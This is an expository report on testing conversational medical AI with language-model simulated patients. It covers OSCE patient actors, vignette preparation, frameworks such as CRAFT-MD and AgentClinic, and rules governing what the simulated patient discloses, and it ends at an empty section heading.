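# Simulated patients played by language models in tests of conversational medical AI

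## Patient actors, vignettes and the simulated consultation

Developers of medical chatbots need to find out how well their systems interview patients before real patients rely on them. One way is to have the chatbot interview a language model that plays the patient. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is enough for it to hold a conversation. The text it receives, called its prompt, can include standing instructions ("you are a patient"), background material and the conversation so far. A language model prompted this way is a simulated patient, and the chatbot that interviews it is the system under test.

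Medical trainees have worked with people who play patients since the 1960s. Medical schools call such a person a "standardized patient" or a "simulated patient". To avoid confusion, in this report a person who plays a patient from a script, whether professional or volunteer, is a "patient actor", and "simulated patient" always means the software.

### Patient actors and the OSCE

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first patient actor at the University of Southern California in 1963. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows had earlier worked under a physician in New York who sat through each student's entire examination of a patient, on the grounds that nobody else was watching the students. This taught Barrows that errors could persist when no one observed them. Later, a patient from a neurology board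 examination admitted to getting even with a rough candidate by faking the findings, moving an abnormal reflex from one side of the body to the other. The incident suggested that a healthy person could perhaps learn to simulate findings too. Barrows coached an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. The role was based on a real patient at the county hospital, including her anxiety, and came with a checklist for recording what each student did.

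Other medical schools complained to the dean about actors in the clinic, but the method spread. Canada added patient actors to its medical licensing examination in 1992 and the United States did so in 2004, according to a history by the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (2014). The American examination's sponsors suspended it in May 2020 because of the pandemic, and the licensing programme, USMLE (2021), announced the following January that it would not return. In teaching, though, patient actors are nearly universal. The literature review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* found that all but 8 of 195 accredited American medical school campuses advertised their use.

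In examinations, patient actors mostly appear in the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a timed practical exam in which candidates move from station to station and perform one task at each. It dates from the 1970s and was a response to a complaint about the older bedside examination. Cleland, Abe and Rethans (2009) explain in *The use of simulated patients in medical education* that a candidate's result in the older exam depended partly on chance, because real patients differ widely in how hard they are to examine and examiners differ in how they mark. An actor who gives every candidate the same presentation removes much of the variation between patients.

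A current example is Britain's test for doctors who qualified abroad, which has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, according to the General Medical Council's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*. In the council's *A sample OSCE station*, the candidate is told only that James Horton, aged 45, has telephoned about a pain in his head. The candidate has to find out the rest during the call, and data gathering is one of the three areas that the examiner marks.

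The actor's script makes it possible to use such a conversation as a measurement. Cleland and colleagues give a simple example, for a hairdresser whose hands are red, itchy and cracking. It lists the complaint and some background, then gives more details under the heading "If asked": the patient had mild eczema as a child, washes their hands often at work, and does not wear rubber gloves. A candidate who never raises childhood skin trouble or gloves will not hear about them. Because all candidates meet the same script, differences in what they find out come largely from the questions they ask.

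There is fair evidence that patient actors work for testing interviewing in particular. *Assessment of clinical skills of residents utilizing standardized patients* (1991) reports a test in which 310 doctors in specialist training each saw 19 patient actors over two half-days. One day of testing gave reproducible estimates of how well a doctor gathered data and conducted an interview, and the study recommended the method chiefly for measuring those skills. It was harder to establish what the scores meant, because they agreed with the judgments of teachers who watched the videotapes but correlated poorly with the usual evaluations of residents, and there was no gold standard to show which measure was right.

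### What a vignette gives away

Tests of medical AI have mostly started from vignettes, which are cheaper than actors. *Simulating Diverse Patient Populations Using Patient Vignettes and Large Language Models* (Denecke and Reichenpfader, 2024) uses the definition of a vignette as a short written description of a person or situation. In medical testing, a vignette describes one patient's case, for which the correct diagnosis is recorded. Medical licensing examinations contain thousands of them, each followed by a question and a handful of possible answers, so it is easy to give them to a language model and score its answers.

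*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative case of a 55-year-old man in intensive care who suddenly develops a rash of small blisters on his trunk and arms. He has had bowel surgery, followed by sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure, and is wrapped tightly in blankets. The blisters stay intact when touched lightly but break under firmer pressure. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a harmless rash caused by blocked sweat ducts.

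The fevers and the blankets matter because they explain the sweating. A doctor at the bedside would have to notice them or think to ask about them, among many facts about this man that have no bearing on his skin. The reader of the vignette gets them in four sentences, already sorted by someone who knew the answer. Multiple-choice options narrow the possible answers further. A system could answer every question of this type correctly and still be unable to conduct an interview, because it never has to decide what to ask.

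Making a system ask for the same facts changes its results. Johri and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, licensing-style vignettes with four answer options, and it chose correctly 82 percent of the time. When it had to obtain the case by interviewing a simulated patient before seeing the same options, it chose correctly 63 percent of the time. In *AgentClinic*, a similar test environment, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis in 52 percent of cases with 20 exchanges and in 25 percent with 10. They also found that a model's score on the written questions only weakly predicted its score in conversation. GPT-4 is long out of date and these percentages are no guide to current systems, but they show that the interview adds a difficulty that the written question leaves out.

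### One consultation, step by step

Johri and colleagues built CRAFT-MD, a test in which an ordinary computer program passes text between three language models.

The program first gives each side its instructions. The system under test is told to act as a doctor in a named specialty. It must ask one question at a time, each no longer than a line, and cover the patient's age and sex, symptoms, medical history, medications and, where needed, family history. Once it is certain, it must give a single diagnosis after the words "Final Diagnosis". The simulated patient receives the full vignette, which the system under test does not see, and rules for answering, chiefly to use lay language and reveal only what was asked.

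In the rash case, the simulated patient begins by reporting a sudden rash with blisters all over the chest and arms. The program copies that sentence into the conversation of the system under test, which returns a question about age and sex. The program copies the question back to the simulated patient, which identifies itself as a 55-year-old man. Further questions cover how long the rash has been there, contact with new substances, and new medications. Both models work from the same dialogue, but only the simulated patient also has the case description.

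Neither needs a memory for this. Denecke and Reichenpfader, who ran a similar interview with GPT-4 as the patient, attached the entire conversation so far to every request. The input therefore grows with each turn, and because commercial providers charge by the length of input and output, later questions cost more. Still, developing their prompt and running three interviews of eleven questions each cost only $3.58 in total.

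A CRAFT-MD conversation ends when the system under test writes "Final Diagnosis" or sends a message that contains no question mark. The second rule is crude, because a message that only expresses sympathy or explains the system's reasoning also ends the consultation. AgentClinic instead sets a fixed limit of 20 exchanges, after which the system must give a diagnosis.

In CRAFT-MD, another copy of GPT-4 grades the conversations. It first extracts the name of the disease from the system's last message. If it finds no diagnosis there, or more than one, the conversation scores zero. Otherwise it compares the name with the correct answer and returns yes or no, accepting synonyms such as "wart" for "verruca vulgaris". In the multiple-choice version, the program instead deletes the system's own diagnosis, shows the system the four options and records which one it picks. Dermatologists also read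 a sample of 180 conversations to check the simulated patient and the grader, and to judge whether the system had taken a complete history.

AgentClinic splits each case among four models. The doctor gets only an objective, the patient gets the history and symptoms, and the moderator has the correct diagnosis and does the grading. The fourth model has the examination findings and test results, and releases them when the doctor orders a test such as a blood pressure reading or an X-ray. The simulated patient in AgentClinic, unlike the one in CRAFT-MD, never receives the results of its own physical examination.

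### Speed and cost

Cleland and colleagues name cost as perhaps the main disadvantage of patient actors, since a school has to recruit, screen and train them, keep reserves for examination days and retain the good ones. A medical school with a few hundred students a year can bear this cost, but chatbot developers want far more conversations and want to repeat them whenever the model changes.

Johri and colleagues compared the time needed with simulated patients and with people playing the patient. They ran 2,000 vignettes five times each to capture the variation in a model's replies, for a total of 10,000 conversations. These took 48 to 72 hours, limited mainly by the speed of access to the commercial models, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. They estimated that the same number of conversations with people playing the patient would take 500 hours of role-play, at about three minutes each,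 and about 650 hours of expert evaluation, at about four minutes each.

The human side of this comparison is an untested estimate. The 500 hours of role-play are, if anything, too low, because they leave out recruitment and training and allow only three minutes per consultation. At the eight minutes of a British OSCE station, the role-play alone would take more than 1,300 hours. The saving in expert time has little to do with who plays the patient. The experts spent 16 hours instead of 650 because they read a sample and left the rest to an automatic grader. (A hundred and eighty conversations, a third of them read twice, at four minutes a reading, comes to exactly 16 hours.) A study with patient actors could sample its transcripts in the same way. The simulated patient itself saves only the role-play and the work of organising it.

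With patients played by language models, developers can repeat a case five times or rerun the whole set of cases on a new version of a model, as Johri and colleagues did with two releases of the open model Mistral. They can also test a system early, while it may still give dangerous advice, because no real patient will act on it.

### What simulated patients are for

Simulated patients are used to test medical AI, to train students and to generate training data, and each use has different requirements. Medical students can practise taking a history with them at any hour, without an actor. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, describe a growing body of work on these "virtual patients" and note that they tend to invent details and drift out of character. Some of this may be tolerable in teaching. Denecke and Reichenpfader argue that a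 practice patient need not be clinically correct in every statement, since real patients also contradict themselves, as long as the main traits of the role stay consistent. To generate training data, developers have models interview simulated patients at scale and then train a medical chatbot on the transcripts, as Google did with its diagnostic system AMIE. They can discard bad conversations before training.

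The simulated patient's errors matter more in testing, because they can distort the system's score. If the patient denies a symptom that is in the vignette, a system that asked the right question may miss the diagnosis and be marked down for it. A system that interviews badly will look good if the patient volunteers the decisive fact in its first sentence.

The value of a score from such a test depends on whether the simulated patient is faithful to its case and, separately, on whether the score carries over to real people. A simulated patient could reproduce its vignette without error and still be far easier to interview than a frightened person who rambles, forgets the name of a drug and answers a different question from the one asked. A test whose simulated patient makes some errors might still rank chatbots correctly.

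Medicine has worked on the same two problems with patient actors for decades. Cleland and colleagues cite studies in which actors visited practising doctors unannounced and the doctors detected 0 to 18 percent of them. They also cite an older comparison in which residents performed no differently with actors than with real patients who had the same complaint. None of this evidence covers language models working from the same scripts.

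## Turning a vignette into what the patient knows

A simulated patient answers from a case file, which developers adapt from material usually written for exam candidates or doctors. The developers' choices determine what the system under test can find out by asking.

### From vignette to facts

Consider an invented case. A 34-year-old woman has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has lodged in an artery of the lung. An exam question about her might run like this:

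> A 34-year-old woman presents with dyspnoea since yesterday and right-sided pleuritic chest pain, of sudden onset. She denies fever and cough. She took an eleven-hour flight last week and uses a combined oral contraceptive. She had asthma in childhood and does not smoke. Her mother has a history of deep vein thrombosis. Pulse is 112 per minute and oxygen saturation is 91%. Chest X-ray is normal. CT pulmonary angiography shows a filling defect in the right lower lobe.

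The developer first removes what the woman could not know. This includes the diagnosis, if the source states it, and here the last three sentences, which give her pulse, oxygen level, X-ray and scan. A diagnosis can also leak through other parts of a record. If the vignette added that doctors had started her on a blood thinner, a simulated patient asked about its medicines would reveal the diagnosis. For *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, a test built from general-practice records, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore removed treatment recommendations along with diagnostic statements. Some medical knowledge has to stay, such as the woman's past asthma, because patients know many of their own past illnesses.

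Next comes the wording. "Dyspnoea" becomes breathlessness, "pleuritic" pain becomes a sharp pain on breathing in, and the mother's deep vein thrombosis becomes a leg clot. The developer then splits the result into facts, each of which someone can check separately:

1. Breathless since yesterday
2. Sudden onset
3. Sharp right-sided pain on breathing in
4. Eleven-hour flight last week
5. Takes the combined contraceptive pill
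6. No fever
7. No cough
8. Childhood asthma
9. Mother once had a leg clot
10. Non-smoker

The file contains nothing about leg pain or swelling. Clots in the lung usually start in a leg vein, so a doctor who suspects one will ask about the legs. The simulated patient has no scripted answer to that question.

Developers have to judge how finely to split a vignette into facts. The first fact combines a symptom with its duration, which another developer might count as two facts. The choice affects scores because coverage is the share of relevant facts that the system draws out. Absent symptoms also count as facts. For example, pneumonia can cause the same kind of pain, but it is less likely without fever and cough.

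Developers differ in how many of these steps they carry out. Johri and colleagues skipped most of them and gave their simulated patient the unedited vignette, so in the case above the patient could in principle describe its own CT scan.

*Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Denecke, 2025) describes a more structured file for a tool that trains students. Its template has separate parts for demographics, medical history, personality and communication, and social circumstances. Each case's title gives only the patient's age, gender and occupation, so that it cannot reveal the diagnosis.

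The most detailed scheme comes from psychiatry. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, turned hospital records into profiles with about twelve facts each. Every fact has a type, a time frame, a source and a rule for when the patient may mention it. They classed 365 of the 2,480 facts as information that only a clinician would have, but kept some of these in the profiles. For example, their sample patient, a woman who constantly fears serious illness, may say that a physical examination found nothing wrong if someone asks directly. This is reasonable, since a real patient would probably have heard the result.

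### What each source distorts

Licensing exams are the largest source of cases. Johri and colleagues started with MedQA, a public collection of 14,369 questions, and kept the 1,804 that asked for a diagnosis. The recorded answer to such a question only has to be the best of four options. Without the options, some of the publicly available skin cases had several possible diagnoses, and the researchers' dermatologists judged that choosing between them required more detail about symptoms, medications or examination findings. A system tested on such a case can therefore score zero for a defensible diagnosis.

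It is hard to tell how much harm this does. The models were more accurate when the researchers counted only cases with a single possible diagnosis. On the other hand, one dermatologist got 87 percent of the skin cases right without answer options, and another got 86 percent right with them, even though they were unsure about many of the public cases and wanted to see a picture.

A second problem with exam questions is that they are on the internet, where AI companies collect training text, so the system under test may have been trained on the case and its answer. If it recognises the woman with the long flight after two replies, it can diagnose her without interviewing her further. Johri and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving GPT-4 the first half of each vignette and asking it to write the second half. A near-copy of the original would have indicated memorisation. They found none,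 but this is weak reassurance because nobody knows how many memorised texts the method misses.

Schmidgall and colleagues, who drew on the same collection for AgentClinic, acknowledge that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may have been trained on it. They argue that turning a question into a conversation breaks the direct link between the question and its answer. That should help prevent word-for-word recall, but it probably helps less when a model recognises an unusual combination of facts.

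Hospital records lack the artificial neatness of exam questions, but access to them is usually restricted, and the patients in them are much sicker than most people who would consult a chatbot. *AIPatient* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) built simulated patients from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 admissions to the critical care units of a Boston hospital. Of the 1,500 patients sampled, 96 percent had arrived as emergencies.

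Records also omit much of what the patient said. Yu and colleagues took symptoms from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they know how the case turned out. Only 176 of the 11,013 extracted symptoms came with a duration. This is partly because 3,062 of them were symptoms the patient denied having, and the extraction may also have missed some durations. Even so, the files lack a duration for nearly every symptom, and that is one of the first things a doctor asks about.

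General-practice records describe patients more like those likely to use a medical chatbot. Chen and colleagues assembled 2,428 cases from visits to a primary-care network. The average case has 4.9 symptoms, but the patient's opening complaint includes only 2.2 of them, so the doctor has to find more than half. This makes the cases useful for testing interviewing. An exam vignette doesn't separate what the patient offered from what the doctor had to ask for, so a developer who wants that division has to invent it.

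The selection of cases also distorts the test. Of the cases that the doctor had managed locally, two senior physicians kept only those in which the recorded evidence was enough to confirm the diagnosis, the disease was common enough in primary care, and the diagnosis and treatment were sound. This makes scoring fair, but it removes the vague complaints that never get a firm diagnosis, which are a large part of a general practitioner's work. The remaining cases are unusually serious. In the test set, 201 of 485 end in a referral to a specialist or emergency department, and oncology is among the most frequent destinations. A system that did well on this mixture might refer far too many people in an ordinary practice.

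Experts can also write cases from scratch. Three dermatologists wrote 100 for Johri and colleagues, checking that each had one most likely diagnosis. No model could have seen these cases before, and the interview lowered accuracy on them just as it did on the public cases, which suggests that memorisation does not explain the drop. But one dermatologist wrote 80 of the 100, and all three modelled their cases on an existing question bank, so the new cases probably share its conventions. The researchers have since published the cases, so later models may have trained on them.

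Language models can also write the cases. Denecke's tool can have a model fill in the whole template, with instructions to choose realistic medications and conditions that suit the patient's age. This costs almost nothing and produces a complete file. But it isn't based on a real patient, and a model asked for a typical pneumonia is likely to produce a textbook case.

### Putting the test results somewhere else

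Taking out the examination findings can make a case unsolvable. The woman's ten facts suggest an embolism, but sudden breathlessness and sharp pain on one side also fit a collapsed lung. A doctor would tell the two apart with an examination and a scan. If the developer deletes those results, the system under test has to guess, but if they stay in the patient's file, the simulated patient knows things that a real patient would not.

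AgentClinic avoids this by giving test results to a separate model, the measurement agent. GPT-4 first sorts each source case into a template with sections for the different participants, and the researchers then check every case by hand. Each medical test ordered by the system being evaluated uses one of its 20 exchanges, leaving one fewer for questions. In the woman's case, her ten facts would go to the simulated patient, and her pulse, oxygen level, X-ray and scan to the measurement agent.

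The measurement agent is also a language model and can make mistakes. One clinician who reviewed the dialogues complained that it had returned only part of a blood count and left out the levels of two clotting factors. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a database could be more reliable.

Chen and colleagues used roughly that method. They instructed a language model to copy each record into fixed fields, leave a field empty if the record had nothing for it, and never assume that a finding was normal. The researchers compared every file with the original record, and clinical experts inspected a fifth of the files. If the system being evaluated requests a test that the original doctor did not order, the response is that the result is unavailable.

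This prevents invented results, but it ties the system to the original doctor's decisions. In one published example, a man with headaches had a brain scan, but the field for it reads only "Brain MRI performed", so a system that orders the scan will not learn what it showed. The instructions to the system under test also list the examinations and tests available for each case, which is a more serious weakness. For the woman with the embolism, that list would include a CT scan of the lung arteries. Few doctors order that scan without suspecting a clot, so the system would get a hint of the diagnosis before asking her anything.

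### Storing the case as a graph

Yu and colleagues took the case out of the prompt altogether. In AIPatient, each record becomes part of a knowledge graph, a database of items joined by labelled links. One discharge summary noted that both of a patient's parents had died of strokes. In the graph, a "family member" link runs from the patient to "both parents", and a "medical history" link runs from there to the stroke. A graph of the invented case would attach the leg clot to the woman's mother in the same way, which makes it harder for the simulated patient to claim the clot as its own.

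Several models work in turn to answer each question. When the doctor asks, "How long have you experienced soreness in your chest?", one model picks out the parts of the graph that seem relevant, and another restates the question in more general terms. A third uses both to write a database query. A fourth checks whether the result answers the question. If it does not, the fourth model rephrases the question and the search runs again. After three failures, the patient replies "I don't know". If the search succeeds, another model puts the result into everyday language that suits the patient's assigned personality.

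The main advantage of this design is that the model writing the reply receives only the retrieved item and the conversation so far. When the doctor asks about fever, it cannot also mention the flight or the contraceptive pill, as it could if the whole case file were in its prompt.

Extraction is the weak point, because if it misses an item, the simulated patient will not know about it in any conversation. Six physicians labelled the medical items in 100 records, two to a record, and another physician settled their disagreements. The best model scored 0.89 against these labels on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses items or adds wrong ones. The two physicians who labelled each record agreed with each other less well, at 0.79, so the extraction was good by human standards.

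### A comparison of raw cases and structured profiles

To save work, a developer could skip this preparation and simply paste the record into a prompt and tell the model to play the patient. Mohammadi and colleagues published a direct comparison of the two approaches in October 2026.

The researchers started from anonymised hospital records with diagnoses assigned by psychiatrists. A language model rewrote each record as an account of a person, also using the official description of the disorder and separately chosen personality traits and cultural details. A second call to the same model checked the account against the record and split it into facts. If the check raised only warnings, the account got one revision. The researchers discarded any account that still had problems, which left 212 of 320. They kept 38 of 40 obsessive-compulsive and related cases but only 36 of 76 mood disorder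 cases, so the filter also changed the mix of disorders.

The comparison used 30 cases, with two simulated patients made from each. One had the structured profile, and the other had the raw case with an instruction to play the patient. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, with a limit of 16 exchanges. Two psychologists interviewed them in Persian. Each psychologist met every case once, half in each version, without knowing which version it was. They wrote down their diagnoses, then saw the original record and rated the patient.

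The psychologists noted at least one error in 4 of the 30 interviews with structured profiles, against 16 of 30 with the raw case. Most of the difference came from how the patients talked. Over-disclosure or implausible insight into the illness fell from 11 interviews to 3, and artificial or clinician-like speech from 12 to 2. Invented clinical facts were rare in both conditions, with two cases in one and one in the other. The raw-case patients scored 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the record, and the gain from structured profiles was small enough to be chance. A current model can apparently stick to a raw record fairly well, but it often discloses too much at once and talks like a clinician.

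The psychologists also reached the recorded diagnosis more often with the structured profiles, in 29 cases compared with 24. This result is harder to interpret because the model that wrote the profiles was given the diagnosis and could add experiences typical of the disorder, which may have made some of these patients closer to textbook cases.

The study is small and covers one model, one language and one branch of medicine. Only one psychologist rated each interview, so it is unknown whether another would have noted the same errors. The structured patients also differed from the raw ones in several ways at once, including their personalities and their rules on disclosure, so it is unclear which differences mattered. Adding a few good rules about brevity and plain language to the raw cases might have closed much of the gap. The selection of cases also favoured the structured method, because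 all 30 came from profiles that had passed the quality check. This excluded the cases, about a third, for which the method had failed to produce a usable patient.

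## Rules for what the patient reveals and when

A simulated patient can stick to its case file and still reveal too much, as the raw-case patients of Mohammadi and colleagues often did. Developers try to prevent this with disclosure rules, and the rules they choose determine how much of the case the system under test has to draw out by asking questions.

### The CRAFT-MD prompt, rule by rule

Johri and colleagues gave their simulated patient eight sentences of instructions, followed by the vignette. They told the model that it was a patient without medical knowledge and had to stay in character. It was to answer from the vignette in one sentence of lay language, reveal only what it was asked, and invent no symptoms. The researchers developed the wording with clinicians and tried it on four vignettes before running the other 2,000.

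Restricting the simulated patient to the facts in the vignette makes the test repeatable. Without that instruction, a language model will make up a plausible patient, and two chatbots given the same case would interview different patients. The drawback is that the patient can't answer questions the vignette doesn't cover. The woman with the embolism from the previous section, for example, can't say what she was doing when the breathlessness began.

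The instruction to reveal only what was asked is meant to prevent over-disclosure, but it is often unclear how much a question covers. In the published conversation about the rash, the system asks whether the man has been in contact with any new substances or environments. He answers no, he has just been in the hospital. The hospital stay could count as an extra fact or as the answer, since a hospital is a new environment. The rule also makes the patient's replies stiff. When the system asks the woman when her breathlessness started, she should say "yesterday" and stop, although most people would add that it came on suddenly. The system has to ask another question to learn that.

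The one-sentence limit reinforces this and is easy for a reader to check. It is a weak limit, because one sentence can contain three facts, as in "I've been breathless since yesterday, it hurts on the right when I breathe in, and I was on an eleven-hour flight last week." It also causes trouble when the system asks several things at once. The dermatologists who checked a sample of the conversations judged 94 percent of the answers relevant and complete, and the incomplete ones typically followed a message containing more than one question.

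Lay language keeps the vignette's technical terms from giving the system conclusions it should reach by questioning the patient. A doctor who writes "pleuritic", for example, has already asked how breathing affects the pain and interpreted the answer. The simulated patients mostly followed the rule. The experts found technical terms in 7 percent of conversations, although every vignette contained some. But translation can remove a clue along with the jargon, as when "pleuritic chest pain" becomes "my chest hurts" and the link with breathing is lost. In CRAFT-MD the model translates afresh in every reply, so the clue may appear in one run of a case but not in another. A developer who translates the case file beforehand can at least check the result.

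The ban on new symptoms protects the system under test from false clues. If the woman invented a fever, a competent system might reasonably diagnose pneumonia and be marked wrong. Johri and colleagues added a warning that the patient "will be penalized" for inventing things, but the penalty exists only in the prompt. The ban also prevents the patient from giving a useful answer to any sensible question that the vignette does not cover, a problem the next section discusses.

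### The opening statement

In CRAFT-MD, the simulated patient writes its own first message. Johri and colleagues also tested whether the system could diagnose from that message alone, without asking any questions. With four answer options, where guessing would give 25 percent, GPT-4 was right 52 percent of the time from the first message and 63 percent after a full interview. Without options, the figures were 13 and 26 percent, so the first message alone led to half as many correct diagnoses as the full interview.

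Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *The Dialogue That Heals*, with a stronger model making the diagnosis. Their test has 3,000 simulated patients, and GPT-5 makes every diagnosis so that the systems under test differ only in how they interview. GPT-5 was right in 40 percent of cases when given only the patient's main complaint, and in 85 percent when given the complete file. With interviews by four leading models of 2025, it was right in 66 to 69 percent. The complaint alone accounts for so much of this accuracy that one more symptom in the patient's opening statement could easily matter more than the difference between two of those interviewers.

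In an early design, described in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024), the patient opens with a brief account of its main symptoms and concerns. How brief this is depends on the model each time. For *TeleMedBench*, a test built around online consultations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote the opening in advance so that every system would start from the same words. They placed it in the conversation as the patient's first message and instructed the simulated patient not to produce another opening.

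Even if the patient's words are fixed, test designers still have to decide how many facts those words should contain. They can get some guidance from records of real visits, such as those Chen and colleagues used, but not from exam vignettes.

### Open, combined and repeated questions

Doctors learn to begin with open questions, such as "tell me more about that", because the patient may mention something they would not have thought to ask about. A simulated patient with its whole case in the prompt can respond to such a question by reciting all of it. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, found that "Please tell me your medical condition", which they call a "cheat question", often led the simulated patient to describe its case in detail, even though its instructions ruled out answering such questions.

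The name suits a system that has learned to exploit the patient, but it is unfair to a doctor's ordinary opening question. If the patient reveals nothing in response to open questions, the test will favour systems that ask many closed ones. A reasonable compromise is for the patient to answer an open question with a little more about the subject already under discussion. In response to "Tell me more about the breathlessness", the patient could say that it began suddenly, but would mention the contraceptive pill only when asked about medicines.

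Combined questions raise a different difficulty. If the patient answers everything, a system can send a list of fifteen questions and collect most of the case in one turn. If the patient answers only part, a system may miss a fact it asked about. Zhu and colleagues have the patient answer every question but limit the system under test, which should normally ask one main question per turn, with an exception for up to four short questions about signs of an emergency. They also tell the simulated patient to consider each warning sign separately, because a blanket "none of those" could deny a symptom that the case file leaves out. Gong and colleagues instead limit each reply to three facts and mark systems down for asking all their questions at once. Some of their patients also, as people do, misunderstand questions with several parts.

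The developers of the State Aware Patient Simulator noticed that a doctor model could get more information from the patient by repeating vague questions. Each "anything else?" prompts the patient model to return to a case file that contains more details. Zhu and colleagues tell their patient that repetition is no reason to supply a detail it has already said it does not know. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 simulator by Schlager and colleagues that takes the opposite approach, in which repeated and targeted questions gradually bring out more medical facts.

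A simulated patient can reveal more when the system repeats a question or when it asks a narrower one. Both policies are reasonable, since people do remember things when a doctor returns to a subject. For a test of interviewing, however, it makes sense to reward only the narrower question. Asking "Have you travelled recently?" after a vague exchange shows that the system has an idea about the cause, which asking "anything else?" a third time does not.

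### Four questions to the same patient

The woman with the embolism has ten facts in her case file. The table shows what she might reveal in response to four questions under three invented rules. Under the loose rule, she answers from the file. Under the strict rule, she opens with one symptom and then reveals only what the doctor specifically asks about. Under the staged rule, each fact has its own condition. She opens with her breathlessness, reveals its onset and the pain when the doctor asks more about the complaint, and mentions the flight if invited to add anything, because she wonders whether she caught something on the plane. She reveals the other facts only when the doctor asks about them specifically.

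| Doctor's question | Loose rule | Strict rule | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What brings you in today?" | Breathless since yesterday, sudden onset, sharp pain on the right, long flight (4) | Breathless since yesterday (1) | Breathless since yesterday (1) |
| "Can you tell me more about that?" | Contraceptive pill, childhood asthma, mother's leg clot (3) | "What would you like to know?" (0) | Sudden onset, sharp pain on the right (2) |
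| "Any fever or cough, and do you take any medicines?" | No fever, no cough; she has already mentioned the pill (2) | No fever, no cough, contraceptive pill (3) | No fever, no cough, contraceptive pill (3) |
| "Is there anything else?" | Non-smoker (1) | "Not that I can think of." (0) | Long flight (1) |
| **New facts released** | **10** | **4** | **7** |

After two general questions that require no medical knowledge, the loose patient has revealed all the facts that suggest an embolism. The strict patient has told the system nothing about the pain, the flight or her mother's clot. The system would need six more specific questions to get the remaining facts one at a time. That would bring the total to ten, the most that Gong and colleagues allow, so the system could not also ask about her legs.

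The strict patient's last answer, "not that I can think of", is also misleading, because she has six more things to say and a doctor could reasonably take it as a sign that the history is complete. The staged patient avoids this only because her developer decided that she would connect the flight with her illness. Another developer could just as reasonably have had her withhold the flight until the doctor asked about travel, and the count would then have been six.

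### Choosing the facts before writing the reply

All the CRAFT-MD rules depend on one model leaving most of the case out of every answer, even though it is given the complete case. Other designs move part of the decision about what to reveal out of the step in which the model writes the answer.

The State Aware Patient Simulator was an early step in this direction. It uses a tracker to classify what the doctor is doing, a memory bank to supply matching information, and a generator to write the reply. For instance, the doctor's opening has its own class, and the patient responds to it with the short overview described earlier.

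Gong and colleagues apply the idea to single facts. They first had GPT-4o break each case into separate items. On every turn, the simulator selects up to three items that bear on the question and bases its reply on them. If asked about medicines, the simulator playing the woman with the embolism would select the pill but not the flight. The researchers wanted to prevent over-disclosure and keep answers relevant. Separate items also make coverage easier to measure, because a grader can track which ones the system has drawn out.

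But the selection can go wrong. If the doctor asks, "Has anything been different in the last few weeks?", the simulator has to treat a flight as relevant. If it doesn't, the system gets no credit for a good question. The limit of three is also arbitrary. It is more than a question about fever needs, but too small for a doctor who properly checks four warning signs at once. AIPatient, which stores its cases as a graph, carries the same risk.

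Du and colleagues also retrieve relevant parts of the record, but they rely mainly on examples of good answers. A simulated patient and several simulated doctors hold practice conversations, and the software stores the answers that pass a check, together with the instructions that mattered for them. For each new question, the software finds similar stored questions and shows the patient how an earlier patient answered them. Du and colleagues hope that a new cheat question will resemble an old one closely enough for the stored example to help.

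A library of examples makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out, whereas withholding the fact from the model does. Clinically trained judges compared answers from the library method with those of a simulated patient given two examples to follow. On cheat questions, they preferred the library method's answers in 51 percent of comparisons and the other patient's in 10 percent, and called the rest a draw. On ordinary questions, most comparisons were draws. The patients ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that theirs still sometimes mishandles unfamiliar or cheat questions.

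### Vague answers that should become precise

Real patients often reveal only part of a fact, whereas the rules described so far treat each fact as either revealed or withheld. For example, a patient may say that something feels wrong in the chest, and the doctor has to find out where, since when and what makes it worse.

In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) made a simulated patient vague in this way to test whether a diagnostic system could compensate with good follow-up questions. The patient must give a symptom's location as "my belly" or "around here", describe the feeling as "weird" or "bad", avoid exact times for its onset and duration, and not know what makes it better or worse. The woman with the embolism would say that her chest had felt bad for a while.

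Three physicians compared the vague patient with the more precise one it was based on. They read 41 conversations, each with two versions of the patient's last reply, and chose the version more typical of real practice. They preferred the vague version in 46 percent of cases and the precise one in 24 percent, but they agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so this is weak evidence. One of them remarked that real patients can usually say roughly where a symptom is.

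A bigger problem with the published instructions is that they never let an answer become precise. Even if the doctor asks exactly where it hurts, the patient must not name a specific spot, so a system that asks the right follow-up question gets "around here" again unless the model departs from the instructions. Two physicians who read ten complete conversations found the vagueness plausible but noticed symptoms turning up abruptly near the end. They also noticed patients offering their own diagnosis, which the instructions encourage by telling fluent patients to name a suspected disease instead of describing the symptom. In the embolism case, a patient who said "I think it's a clot" would give away the diagnosis the system is supposed to find.

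A developer who wants the patient to give more precise answers to more specific questions can store two versions of a fact. The patient would answer a general question with "my chest hurts", and a question about the pain's location or about breathing with "it's a sharp pain on the right when I breathe in". The disclosure rules that Mohammadi and colleagues attached to each fact could specify when the patient gives the precise version. The grader would then have to decide whether the vague version earns any credit for coverage.

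### Disclosure that depends on trust

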